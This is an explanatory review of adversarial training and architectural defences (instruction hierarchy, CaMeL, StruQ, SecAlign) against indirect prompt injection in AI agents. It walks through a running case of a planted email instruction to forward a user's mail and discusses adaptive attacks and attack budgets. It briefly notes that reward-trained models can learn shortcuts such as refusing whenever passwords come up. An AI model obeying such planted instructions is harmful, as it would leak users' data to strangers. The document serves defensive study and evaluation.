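# Adversarial training against prompt injection: how well it works and how far companies' claims can be checked

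## What indirect prompt injection is and what adversarial training does about it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through tools such as a mail client, web browser or code interpreter. The attack is indirect because the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read, rather than talking to the agent. The aim is to make the agent act for the attacker instead of its user. In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model, collects the attacks, and trains the model further on them so that it learns to ignore planted instructions and finish the user's task. Several companies say that they do this and that their current agents run on models trained this way. Researchers disagree about how much the training achieves, partly because a few terms are used loosely.

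### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary software that assembles its input and runs its tool calls. The input begins with the developer's system prompt, which describes the agent's role and lists its tools, followed by the user's request. The model replies with plain text or a tool call. After running a tool call, the software adds the result to the end of the conversation and invokes the model again. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, this cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

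He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injection, write what the model has in front of it at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (s,\; t_u,\; a_{1:t-1},\; o_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $s$ is the developer's system prompt, $t_u$ the user's task, $a_{1:t-1}$ everything the agent has written and done so far, and $o_{1:t-1}$ everything its tools have returned. Strangers may have written parts of $o$. The model picks its next action based on all of $H_t$.

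Before the model receives this list, software turns it into a single string, with a label on each message for its role (system, user, tool) and special markers between messages. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), another training study, notes that a well-written library protects the markers, so that nothing a stranger types into an email can become a genuine user message. That protection is conventional engineering, but to the model the label is just more input. Nothing in the machinery forces the model to treat words under a tool label as information and words under a user label as orders. It has to learn the difference from examples, and so far it learns it imperfectly.

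Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread mail. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns five messages. Four are ordinary, but the fifth, from an unknown sender, contains a paragraph about a meeting and then a sentence telling AI assistants to forward the user's other messages to an outside address. The agent was right to fetch and read all five messages, since the user asked for a summary and it cannot summarise what it has not read. The attack succeeds if the model, with all five messages in its context, next writes a call to the forwarding tool instead of a summary. The software will execute that call exactly as it executed the call to fetch the mail, because it cannot distinguish between them.

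*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its own testing, uses nearly the same case as its running example. Shi, Lin and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The attack depends on models following instructions found in text, which developers have spent years teaching them to do.

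### Why refusing is not enough

In *direct* prompt injection the attacker is the user, who types the malicious input, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim. A jailbreak is a direct injection that aims to get past a model's safety training, for example to extract text the developer has forbidden.

A model can refuse a jailbreak without losing anything of value, because the request itself is harmful. An agent that stops at the fifth email prevents the theft but leaves its user without a summary. According to He and colleagues, the agent must ignore the planted text and still use the harmless material around it. Stopping at anything suspicious would also let any stranger halt the agent with a single email.

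General safety training does not help much against indirect prompt injection either. Forwarding an email is harmless in itself, and users often request it. Shi and colleagues observe that a model that never wrote a hateful or dangerous sentence could still follow a planted instruction to forward an email, because the instruction looks legitimate.

An agent that summarizes mail can ignore every instruction in its tool results, but a coding assistant can't. OpenAI's rule is that tool results carry no authority by default, but it notes that a user who asks for a new feature expects the assistant to follow the project's README file and the comments in the code. Because the user has given these files some authority without saying so, the assistant has to judge which instructions the user would have wanted and how much harm a wrong guess could do. Much research sets this difficulty aside. Chen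 and colleagues assume that the agent already knows which inputs to trust, and leave out cases in which it must work that out from context. This assumption makes experiments cleaner, but good results obtained under it may not carry over to an agent that reads a code repository full of files it can only partly trust.

### From Bing Chat to the instruction hierarchy

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people noticed that text typed into applications built on GPT-3 could override the developer's instructions. The indirect form came a few months later. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that retrieving outside material blurs the line between data and instructions for a model, so an attacker needs no access to the victim's conversation. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on the code-completion tool GitHub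 Copilot, and on mock applications they built with search, email, an address book and a memory. Planted text steered the models, and in most cases its effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat also accepted prompts from a web page that were of a kind it blocked when a user typed them. The paper established that the problem existed in a product people were using, but it demonstrated attacks without measuring how often they succeeded, and the code-completion attack was much less effective inside larger programs.

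A year later, OpenAI researchers proposed a general defense in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, and proposed ranking instructions by source, with system messages first, user messages next and tool results last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, ignore one that does not, and refuse only when it has no other way to proceed. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the offending instruction. For web pages and tool results, they simplified the rule and treated every instruction as one to ignore. The trained model resisted more attacks, including injections through tools that were not used in its training, but it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. The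 researchers added that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and said they planned more explicit adversarial training next.

OpenAI has since put a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI training set for the hierarchy, give the rule a formal version. Let $R_0$ be all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counted from the top. Once the model has taken in that role's instructions, the acceptable responses are

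$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap C_i,$$

provided that this set has any members. If it has none, $R_i$ is simply $R_{i-1}$.

Each role in turn may narrow the set of acceptable responses, and the model disregards a role's instructions if they would leave no acceptable response. This rule works for open contradictions, such as when a system prompt protects a password and a user demands it. Applied literally to the mail example, though, it lets the attack through, because the agent can both summarise the mail and forward it. The hierarchy blocks the attack only with a further premise, which Wallace and colleagues supply, that an instruction unrelated to the user's task counts as a conflict even if the agent could obey both. The README case shows that it can be hard to judge whether an instruction is unrelated, and the model has to learn this from training examples.

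### The formula behind adversarial training

Adversarial training is older than language-model agents. It comes from image recognition, where researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,W_\theta(x,y)\,], \qquad W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

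Here $W_\theta(x,y)$ is the greatest loss an attacker can cause on one input. The other symbols come from work on images and apply imperfectly to agents.

| Symbol | Image classifier | Agent that reads mail |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts | the same |
| $x$ | an image | the system prompt, the user's request and the mail |
| $y$ | the correct label | the response that carries out the user's task |
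| $\mathcal{D}$ | the distribution that images and labels come from | the tasks and mailboxes the agent will meet |
| $\delta$ | a small change to the pixels | the planted text, inserted and not literally added |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | all the changes the attacker may make | all the texts the attacker could place where the agent will read them |
| $L$ | the loss, which is high when the model gives the wrong label | high when the agent departs from the user's task, for instance by forwarding the mail |

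The inner maximum, $\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}$, is the attack, which finds the permitted change that causes the highest loss for a given input and model. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over all inputs. The outer minimum, $\min_{\theta}$, is the training, which looks for parameters that keep the average low. Success would guarantee that no permitted attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of, because if the loss is small at the worst $\delta$, it is small at every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$.

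With images, an attacker can plausibly get close to the inner maximum, because $\mathcal{S}$ is a small region around each picture and pixel values vary continuously, so the attacker can follow the slope of the loss uphill. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar losses, which suggested that much higher losses would be hard to find, though they could not rule out an isolated peak. Training against good attacks did not always produce a robust network. Against the strongest attacks they tested, their best networks correctly classified more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits but 46 per cent of small colour photographs.

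Text lacks most of these advantages. Words are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient from one sentence to a slightly more harmful one and has to try combinations of words instead. *LocalAlign* (2026), which proposes a less computationally demanding substitute, estimates that the full search takes more than ten thousand times as much computation as normal training. $\mathcal{S}$ is also no longer a small region around an original input, since a stranger's email can contain a joke, a fake error message or ten pages of contract law, in any language.

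So developers put something else in place of the inner maximum. They gather a finite collection of attacks, call it $\mathcal{A}$, and train against that:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{A}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The inequality holds because every attack in $\mathcal{A}$ is also in $\mathcal{S}$. Training pushes down the left side, but the user's safety depends on the right side, and the formula gives no bound on the gap between them. Models often generalise to some degree from the attacks they have met to those they have not, but this is not guaranteed and has to be tested by experiment. Most disputes about hardened agents are ultimately about the size of the gap between the two sides.

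People also use the term "adversarial training" for methods that take very different amounts of effort. Shi and colleagues apply it to any method that trains on adversarial data. He and colleagues include methods whose attacks come from fixed templates. Chen and colleagues reserve it for training on attacks that are as strong as possible, which in its full form means attacking the latest version of the model at every step. They found no earlier success against prompt injection under this narrower definition. Below, the term means further training on attacks from any source. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it "adversarially trains" its agent unless they also know where the attacks came from.

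### Finding, training, testing, releasing

Adversarial training is a repeated cycle that begins with red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. They plant instructions in simulated inboxes, documents and web pages and keep the ones that succeed. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but soon could not keep up with the model's development and switched to automated attackers. These are language models that propose an injection, check the target's response, and revise the injection.

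The developer then pairs each successful attack with a correct answer, often the one the model itself gives on the same task with the planted text removed. The developer may train the agent to imitate that answer, or may use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts the task many times and earns a reward when it does the user's work and not the attacker's. Guo and colleagues warn that models trained on rewards can learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, so they included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusal counts as failure.

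Next, the developer tests the trained model on ordinary tasks and on attacks that were not used in training. If the results are acceptable, the developer releases the model. Outsiders then find attacks that the red team missed, and the developer adds these to the collection $\mathcal{A}$ before training the next version on it.

Developers differ in when they generate the attacks used for training. In the method He and colleagues describe, the red team attacks the original model, and those attacks stay fixed during training. Guo and colleagues instead give an attacking model a limited number of tries against the current version at each training step. The attacker's parameters never change, but its attacks get harder because its feedback comes from an increasingly robust model. This is closer to the formula, where the worst $\delta$ depends on the current $\theta$, but it takes more compute.

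A more successful red team does not necessarily produce a safer model. He and colleagues compared two automated attackers on the same small model. Training on the results of the attacker that succeeded about twice as often left the agent *less* robust to unfamiliar attacks. They attribute this to the attacker finding one trick and repeatedly rewording it. Thousands of successes of that kind add little variety to the attack set $\mathcal{A}$.

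### What the test figures measure

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as one attack. Shi and colleagues take the most effective planted text their attacker produced and measure the share of several hundred new conversations in which it works. Chen and colleagues report a rate "at 800", meaning that the attacker gets 800 attempts at each task, so the two papers' percentages should not be compared directly.

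The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets against one scenario, and it can matter more than any other factor. If an agent falls for one attempt in a thousand and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-0.001)^k$. That is 0.1 per cent for a single attempt and 55 per cent for 800. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while some tasks may resist every attempt, so the success rate at one budget can't be safely calculated from the rate at another and has to be measured.

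A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written before anyone examined the defence. It is easy to run and repeat, but incomplete, because real attackers also try attacks outside the set. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence or revises the attack after seeing how the agent responds. As He and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers tend to use "adaptive" to mean that the attacker knows the defence, while security researchers tend to mean that the attacker revises the attack through repeated attempts. A defence can therefore pass an adaptive test in one sense without being tested in the other. The choice of test can reverse the conclusion about a defence. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier hardened model, had single-digit success rates in static tests, but Chen and colleagues report rates above 95 per cent for the strongest adaptive attacks.

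An agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations also need to measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Some studies add utility under attack, the share of user tasks the agent completes with the planted text present. This measure would reveal an agent that abandons the user's task when it encounters that text.

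Finally, test results depend on whether the testers attacked the model alone or the whole product. Resistance trained into the model is a model-level defence. System-level safeguards are added around the model, such as a classifier that scans incoming text, permissions that keep the mail agent from writing to unknown addresses, or a request for the user's confirmation before anything is sent. Shi and colleagues tested the model alone and note that the products built on it have further guardrails. A company could instead report results for the whole product, where a low rate of successful attacks may be largely due to the confirmation request, even if training contributed nothing.

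### Closing a hole and making it smaller

Wallace and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. This closes the vulnerability, meaning that it stops the whole class of attacks without anyone having to list them. In terms of the formula, the loss stays low for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$.

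Lowering the attack success rate is a more modest achievement. It means that fewer attacks from a given collection succeed within a given budget. It does not necessarily achieve a third goal, raising the attacker's cost. Suppose a hardened agent resists 99 of the 100 planted texts in a test but falls for the remaining one every time. The attack success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker who has found the one text that works succeeds every time and can send it to everybody who uses the agent. Shi and colleagues concentrate on reusable attacks for that reason. Finding a highly effective one against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost them less than ten dollars.

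If training raised the cost of a successful attack from ten dollars to ten thousand, most attackers would go elsewhere, and the rest would need so many attempts that somebody might notice. Shi and colleagues defend their training on these grounds, while saying in the same report that it will not make the model immune. This is a respectable defence, because a security measure can be useful without stopping every attack. But claims that training closes a vulnerability, lowers the success rate of attacks, or raises their cost need different evidence. One successful attack refutes the claim that a vulnerability is closed, and no number of failed attacks can prove it. A claim of a lower success rate needs to specify the attacks tested, the attacker's budget, and whether the attacker could adapt. The useful evidence for a higher cost is a curve showing how the success rate climbs as attempts increase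 from one to a hundred to several thousand, and whether it levels off.

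## Arguments for and against closing the vulnerability by training

Security researchers have four main reasons for doubting that training can close the vulnerability. People often conflate them, but some support stronger conclusions than others. Those who reply to these arguments show that some fail, but concede others and propose a more modest goal.

### One channel for instructions and data

The most common argument starts from the single stream of text that a model receives.

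1. The model takes in trusted instructions and untrusted data as one sequence and computes its next action from all of it.
2. Nothing except the model's learned parameters stops text in the data from changing that action.
3. Training adjusts the parameters, which makes some actions more probable and others less. It does not add a rule that the model is unable to break.
4. So training can make it less likely that the model obeys planted text, but cannot rule it out.

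In the mail example, let $a^{*}$ be the call that forwards the user's messages. A language model never gives any output a probability of exactly zero, but that is harmless in itself, since one in a trillion trillion is as good as zero. The quantity that matters is

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; p_\theta(a^{*} \mid H_t \text{ with } \delta \text{ planted in it}),$$

the probability of the forwarding call once the attacker has chosen the best possible text. Training pushes this probability down for the texts in the training set. Nobody knows how to compute it over all texts.

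The fix for SQL injection, an older attack on databases, was the parameterised query. When a website looks up a customer by name, the program first sends the database a command with a blank where the name will go. The database parses the command and sets its structure before the name is filled in, so the name can contain anything without changing that structure.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against expecting the cure for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, whereas for a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection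 in LLM Agents*, trace the difference to grammar. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell where a command stops, but English has no grammar that would separate an order from a report of an order. A developer can put an email in a labelled blank in a prompt, and chat formats do roughly that, but the model interprets the template and the email together, so the meaning of the instructions is not fixed beforehand.

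David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore argues that developers should make attacks less likely and less harmful, and should keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He does not claim certainty, writing only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

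Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Let $Z$ be the model's internal representation of a piece of text, and suppose that an ideal guesser has to decide from $Z$ alone whether the text came from a trusted source. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the guesser's error rate is

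$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two distributions of representations never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Any overlap means some errors. They add that a finite training set cannot certify a model's behaviour on the endless rewordings of a text, and conclude that perfect prevention inside such a model is impossible.

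The proof does not fully support the conclusion. Overlap is certain for raw word vectors, since "the" has the same vector wherever it appears, but Pant and colleagues only assume it for the later layers, where the model has taken context into account. A model may also behave correctly on untested wording even if training does not certify that it will. In Pant and colleagues' small experiment, two open models refused the harmful requests under all five attacks tried. The argument supports only the weaker claim that finite training cannot *guarantee* separation. Narisetty and colleagues defend that claim and explicitly reject the stronger one that trained defences always fail.

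Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors that represent data, so the model receives a different vector for the same word depending on whether it arrived as instruction or as data. The modified models separate the two better even without safety training. Pant and colleagues count this as the kind of architecture they conclude is needed. That seems generous, because a rotated vector is a very good label but the model must still learn to act on it.

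The best reply to the one-channel argument is that people also receive trusted instructions and untrusted text through the same channel. An office assistant reads both her employer's instructions and letters from strangers, but if a stranger's letter tells her to send the firm's files to an unknown address, she doesn't, because she knows whom she works for and what the request would mean. A capable enough model might judge context in the same way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes a similar view. It compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people, and predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a human, though it adds that this is not always feasible or cost-effective.

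This reply does show that the lack of a boundary doesn't mean attacks will keep working. It still offers no guarantee that they will fail, since careful people fall for scams. OpenAI doesn't rely on this reply alone. The same post compares detecting an attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, as a firm caps the refunds its support staff can issue.

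The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models resist prompt injection better. Shi and colleagues, who had tested successive Gemini models since early 2024, saw large gains in general ability without similar gains in robustness, though they cite preliminary evidence that deliberate reasoning helps. Newer models do better against fixed attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that 36 per cent of 949 attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work. The comparison also cannot show whether the improvement came from greater intelligence or from training on injections.

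The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. One important difference is that every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a text that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the others, whereas people vary in which scams fool them.

### Attacks nobody has found yet

Developers train on a finite collection of attacks, but attackers can write a practically unlimited number of texts. In *SoK*, a survey of how people construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that there are about $10^{250}$ possible strings of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training therefore protects against known attacks and, to an unknown extent, against others. Shi and colleagues call that further protection "unquantifiable".

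They also claim more broadly, on behalf of Google DeepMind, that by current academic consensus the vulnerability is "not fully solvable" through training alone. The research they cite for this goes back to about 2013 and mostly concerns adversarial examples, the subtly altered images that adversarial training was first meant to counter.

Several results from that literature suggest that the problem is fundamental. Fawzi and colleagues (2015) derived upper limits on how robust certain simple classifiers can be. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a network must identify which of two concentric spheres, in hundreds of dimensions, a point lies on. Networks that were almost perfect on random points still misclassified points very close to typical ones, and the researchers proved that any classifier with even a small error rate on this task must do the same. High average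 accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness in the worst case. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks rely on patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the right label, and that these patterns make the networks both accurate and vulnerable.

"Consensus" is still a strong word for this, because Pang and colleagues (2022), whom Shi and colleagues also cite, suggest that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled. The theorems cover simple or artificial cases, and none of them is about agents reading email. The track record is perhaps better evidence. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that adversarial examples in vision remain an open problem after more than a decade of research, and Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy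 settings. Text might be easier than vision in one respect, because a planted instruction, unlike altered pixels, usually has to convey what the attacker wants, which gives a model something to recognise.

A rebuttal would have to show that a finite set of examples can cover the unlimited space. Damianakis and Psounis begin to make this case. Nearly all of those $10^{250}$ strings are useless to an attacker, and the ones that work seem to rely on a small number of strategies, which they sort into six classes. If a model could learn to resist each class as a whole, developers wouldn't need to list every attack in it. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of more than 440,000 attacks, labelled thousands of them, and found that attacks usually combine several techniques drawn from only a few classes. But they present the six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks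 could refute. They also found that attackers who adapted to their target favoured strategies that standard test sets underrepresent, so a developer who trained on those sets would have too few examples of those strategies.

Another reply is that training need not close the vulnerability if it makes attacks succeed very rarely. The question is then how much risk is tolerable, which is often the right question. If an agent only reads restaurant reviews and recommends a place to eat, a successful attack leads to a bad dinner. If it pays invoices, the same success rate may be ruinous. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objects in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1 per cent. A low average success rate in testing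 is therefore reassuring only where a successful attack does little harm, or where attackers have little chance to find text that works and reuse it.

### The attacker moves after release

A developer fixes the model's parameters at release, so the trained defence stays the same while that version is in use. Attackers can open accounts, experiment on the model for as long as they like, and adapt their attacks to the defence. They need one text that works, and the developer will usually learn of it only after someone has used or reported it.

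Attackers do move second, but this is not an independent reason to think that training must fail. It matters only if training leaves a gap. Attackers have had decades to study parameterised queries, and moving second has not helped them because those queries leave no gap to find. If training does leave one, moving second makes it worse, because the attacker can concentrate on the weakest point and a good test result obtained before release may not last.

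The usual answer is deterrence, the ground on which Shi and colleagues defend their training. David C adds that attackers probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can give an early warning. Whether this deters anyone depends on the sums involved. Suppose finding a working text costs $C$, the attacker can send it to $N$ users, it succeeds against a share $p$ of them, and each success is worth $v$. The attack pays when

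$$N \, p \, v > C.$$

If hardening raises $C$ to 10,000 dollars and cuts $p$ to 1 per cent, an attacker who gains 20 dollars per victim earns 2,000 dollars from attacking 10,000 users and so loses money. Attacking 100,000 users earns 20,000 dollars, which makes a profit. Training can raise $C$ and lower $p$, but it limits $N$ only if the developer discovers the attack and ships a fix quickly. Early warnings don't help if the attacker practises on a private account where the tool calls look like the account holder's own activity.

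So the goal of deterrence is an agent that is seldom worth hijacking, rather than one that nobody can hijack. OpenAI has accepted a goal of this kind, stating that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Instructions the user wants followed

An agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds in data, so the simplest rule to teach it, ignoring them all, fails well beyond the case of the coding assistant and its README file. For example, a checkout page tells the visitor to log in first, and an agent that ignores this can't buy anything. Developers can't draw up a list of safe sentences either, because the same sentence may be trustworthy in a site's own menu and suspect in a customer review. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions to follow, and an attacker can try to make a planted instruction look like one the user would accept.

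*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. Each task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to use at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Most defences had achieved their good results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which only six of the 97 tasks require replanning. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 53 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks. With one filter, a separate model that screens incoming text for injections, it completed none, and with another it completed 10 per cent, because the filters could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55 per cent. Attacks against it succeeded about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo. The attacks used one well-known template, so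 a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

The comparison with a careful person is a good rebuttal here. The argument defeats a blanket rule, but training can instead aim at judgement about context, which a model might learn and a crude filter lacks. If anything, the need for judgement is a reason to train. But training is unlikely to remove the vulnerability entirely, because attackers can mislead an agent that uses judgement by passing off malicious content as something legitimate, such as a checkout page, without getting it to break a rule.

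### What a guarantee would look like

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose to accept that the model is fallible and constrain the system around it. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be *impossible* for that text to trigger a harmful action. Of the six designs they describe, one protects against malicious text in the user's own prompt, and the other five limit what planted text can do.

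| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the agent, which cannot use what it fetches either |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
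| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the data | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a complete program, which ordinary software then runs on the data | Change values inside the program, such as the text of a message |

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system of the last kind. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, a privileged model sees that request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the unread messages, pass them to a quarantined model to summarise, show the result. Software called an interpreter then runs the program. The fifth email may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program contains no call to forward anything. In the notation used for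 agents earlier, the privileged model computes a program $\pi = P(s, t_u)$ from the system prompt and the user's task, without the tool results $o$. Therefore

$$\text{tools that run} \;\subseteq\; \text{tools named in } \pi, \qquad \text{for every } \delta \in \mathcal{S}.$$

This guarantee covers every $\delta$, which training cannot do, and it doesn't require collecting any attacks. It holds however easily the models are fooled, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the request contains only the user's own words. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request breaks the second condition.

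The guarantee, called control-flow integrity, covers which tools run but not whether the data is true. The fifth email can still put a false statement into the summary. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a message and send him a reminder, sending mail is part of the program, so the guarantee does not stop planted text from supplying the wrong address. CaMeL guards against this by tagging each value with its origin. As Willison describes it, the interpreter checks an address from an untrusted message against a policy and asks the user to approve an unknown recipient. Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and users who face constant requests for approval start to click yes automatically. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems and says that prompt injection is not solved.

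### What the guarantee costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that in CaMeL's original evaluation, an agent under attack completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These drawbacks are modest, but other tests have found larger ones. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an agent with CaMeL completed 30 per cent of tasks and used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026) ran CaMeL on small models, where it let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per episode instead of 28,000.

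How much usefulness CaMeL gives up depends heavily on the kind of task. Its planner must foresee every step before it has seen any data, which is easy for "summarise my mail" but hard for "do whatever this form asks". On Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. The test's design largely explains this result, since every task requires replanning, which CaMeL forbids, but many real tasks require it too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner wrote programs with about 40 branches to cover pop-ups and failed clicks it could not observe, and the agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also use fake buttons to steer the agent down a branch that the planner had written for another purpose.

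CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it on professional tasks shared by several agents, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They also found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend from one agent to several. An agent can include untrusted text in its request to a second agent, which then treats the text as its user's words. They closed this gap by sending data between agents separately from instructions, which lowered completion by about three more points.

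*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principle and found no measurable gain in security, while a model trained against injections did show one. The result does not apply to CaMeL itself, but it is a reason not to assume that every safeguard outside the model beats training. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Their designs make agents safer by limiting the tasks they can do, so a company that wants to sell a general-purpose agent has to rely at least partly on the model's trained judgement.

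Published results for these external designs also come mostly from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested one design, Progent, which restricts each tool call, against a hand-written attack adapted to the defence. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8 per cent to 4.2 per cent, and the adapted attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They used one small model and one attack template, and they leave open whether an attacker with stronger optimisation methods would succeed.

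## Training experiments on open models

Only experiments can show whether a model trained on some attacks resists others. Most public experiments use open models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, so researchers can compare the same model before and after training. The experiments differ mainly in their training signal, the feedback the model gets on its response to an attack.

### Imitating a good answer

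The simplest signal is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a correct answer. StruQ, a defence published in 2025, works this way. The model sees a user's task together with data that contains a planted instruction, in a format that keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. Its target is the answer it should have given if the instruction had not been there. For an agent, He and colleagues write the loss as

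$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the original model took at step $t$ without an attack, $H'_t$ is the same context with planted text in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$ is the probability the model now gives to that action. In the mail example, the developer records a run on five harmless messages, plants an instruction in the fifth, and trains the model to write the recorded summary anyway. If the model strays from the recorded run, the recording contains no example of how to recover.

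This kind of training had already produced near-zero attack success rates by 2023. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark with 250 malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to coding questions. The researchers trained two small chat models to give the answers GPT-4 had given to the same questions without the attack. On the larger one, Vicuna-13B, the success rate of attack types absent from training fell from 15.3 to 0.5 per cent. But the attacks were fixed, and the models only wrote text and had no tools to misuse. Vicuna-13B's score for general conversation also fell from 5.2 to 4.6 out of 10, and to 1.7 in a version trained on the benchmark's own terse answers. These results show that a small chat model can learn to ignore plain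 instructions in quoted text, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who keeps trying.

### Preferring one answer to another

Preference optimisation shows the model two responses to an input that contains an attack and trains it to favour the response that serves the user. SecAlign first applied this method to prompt injection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) refined it in *Meta SecAlign* and released two hardened versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

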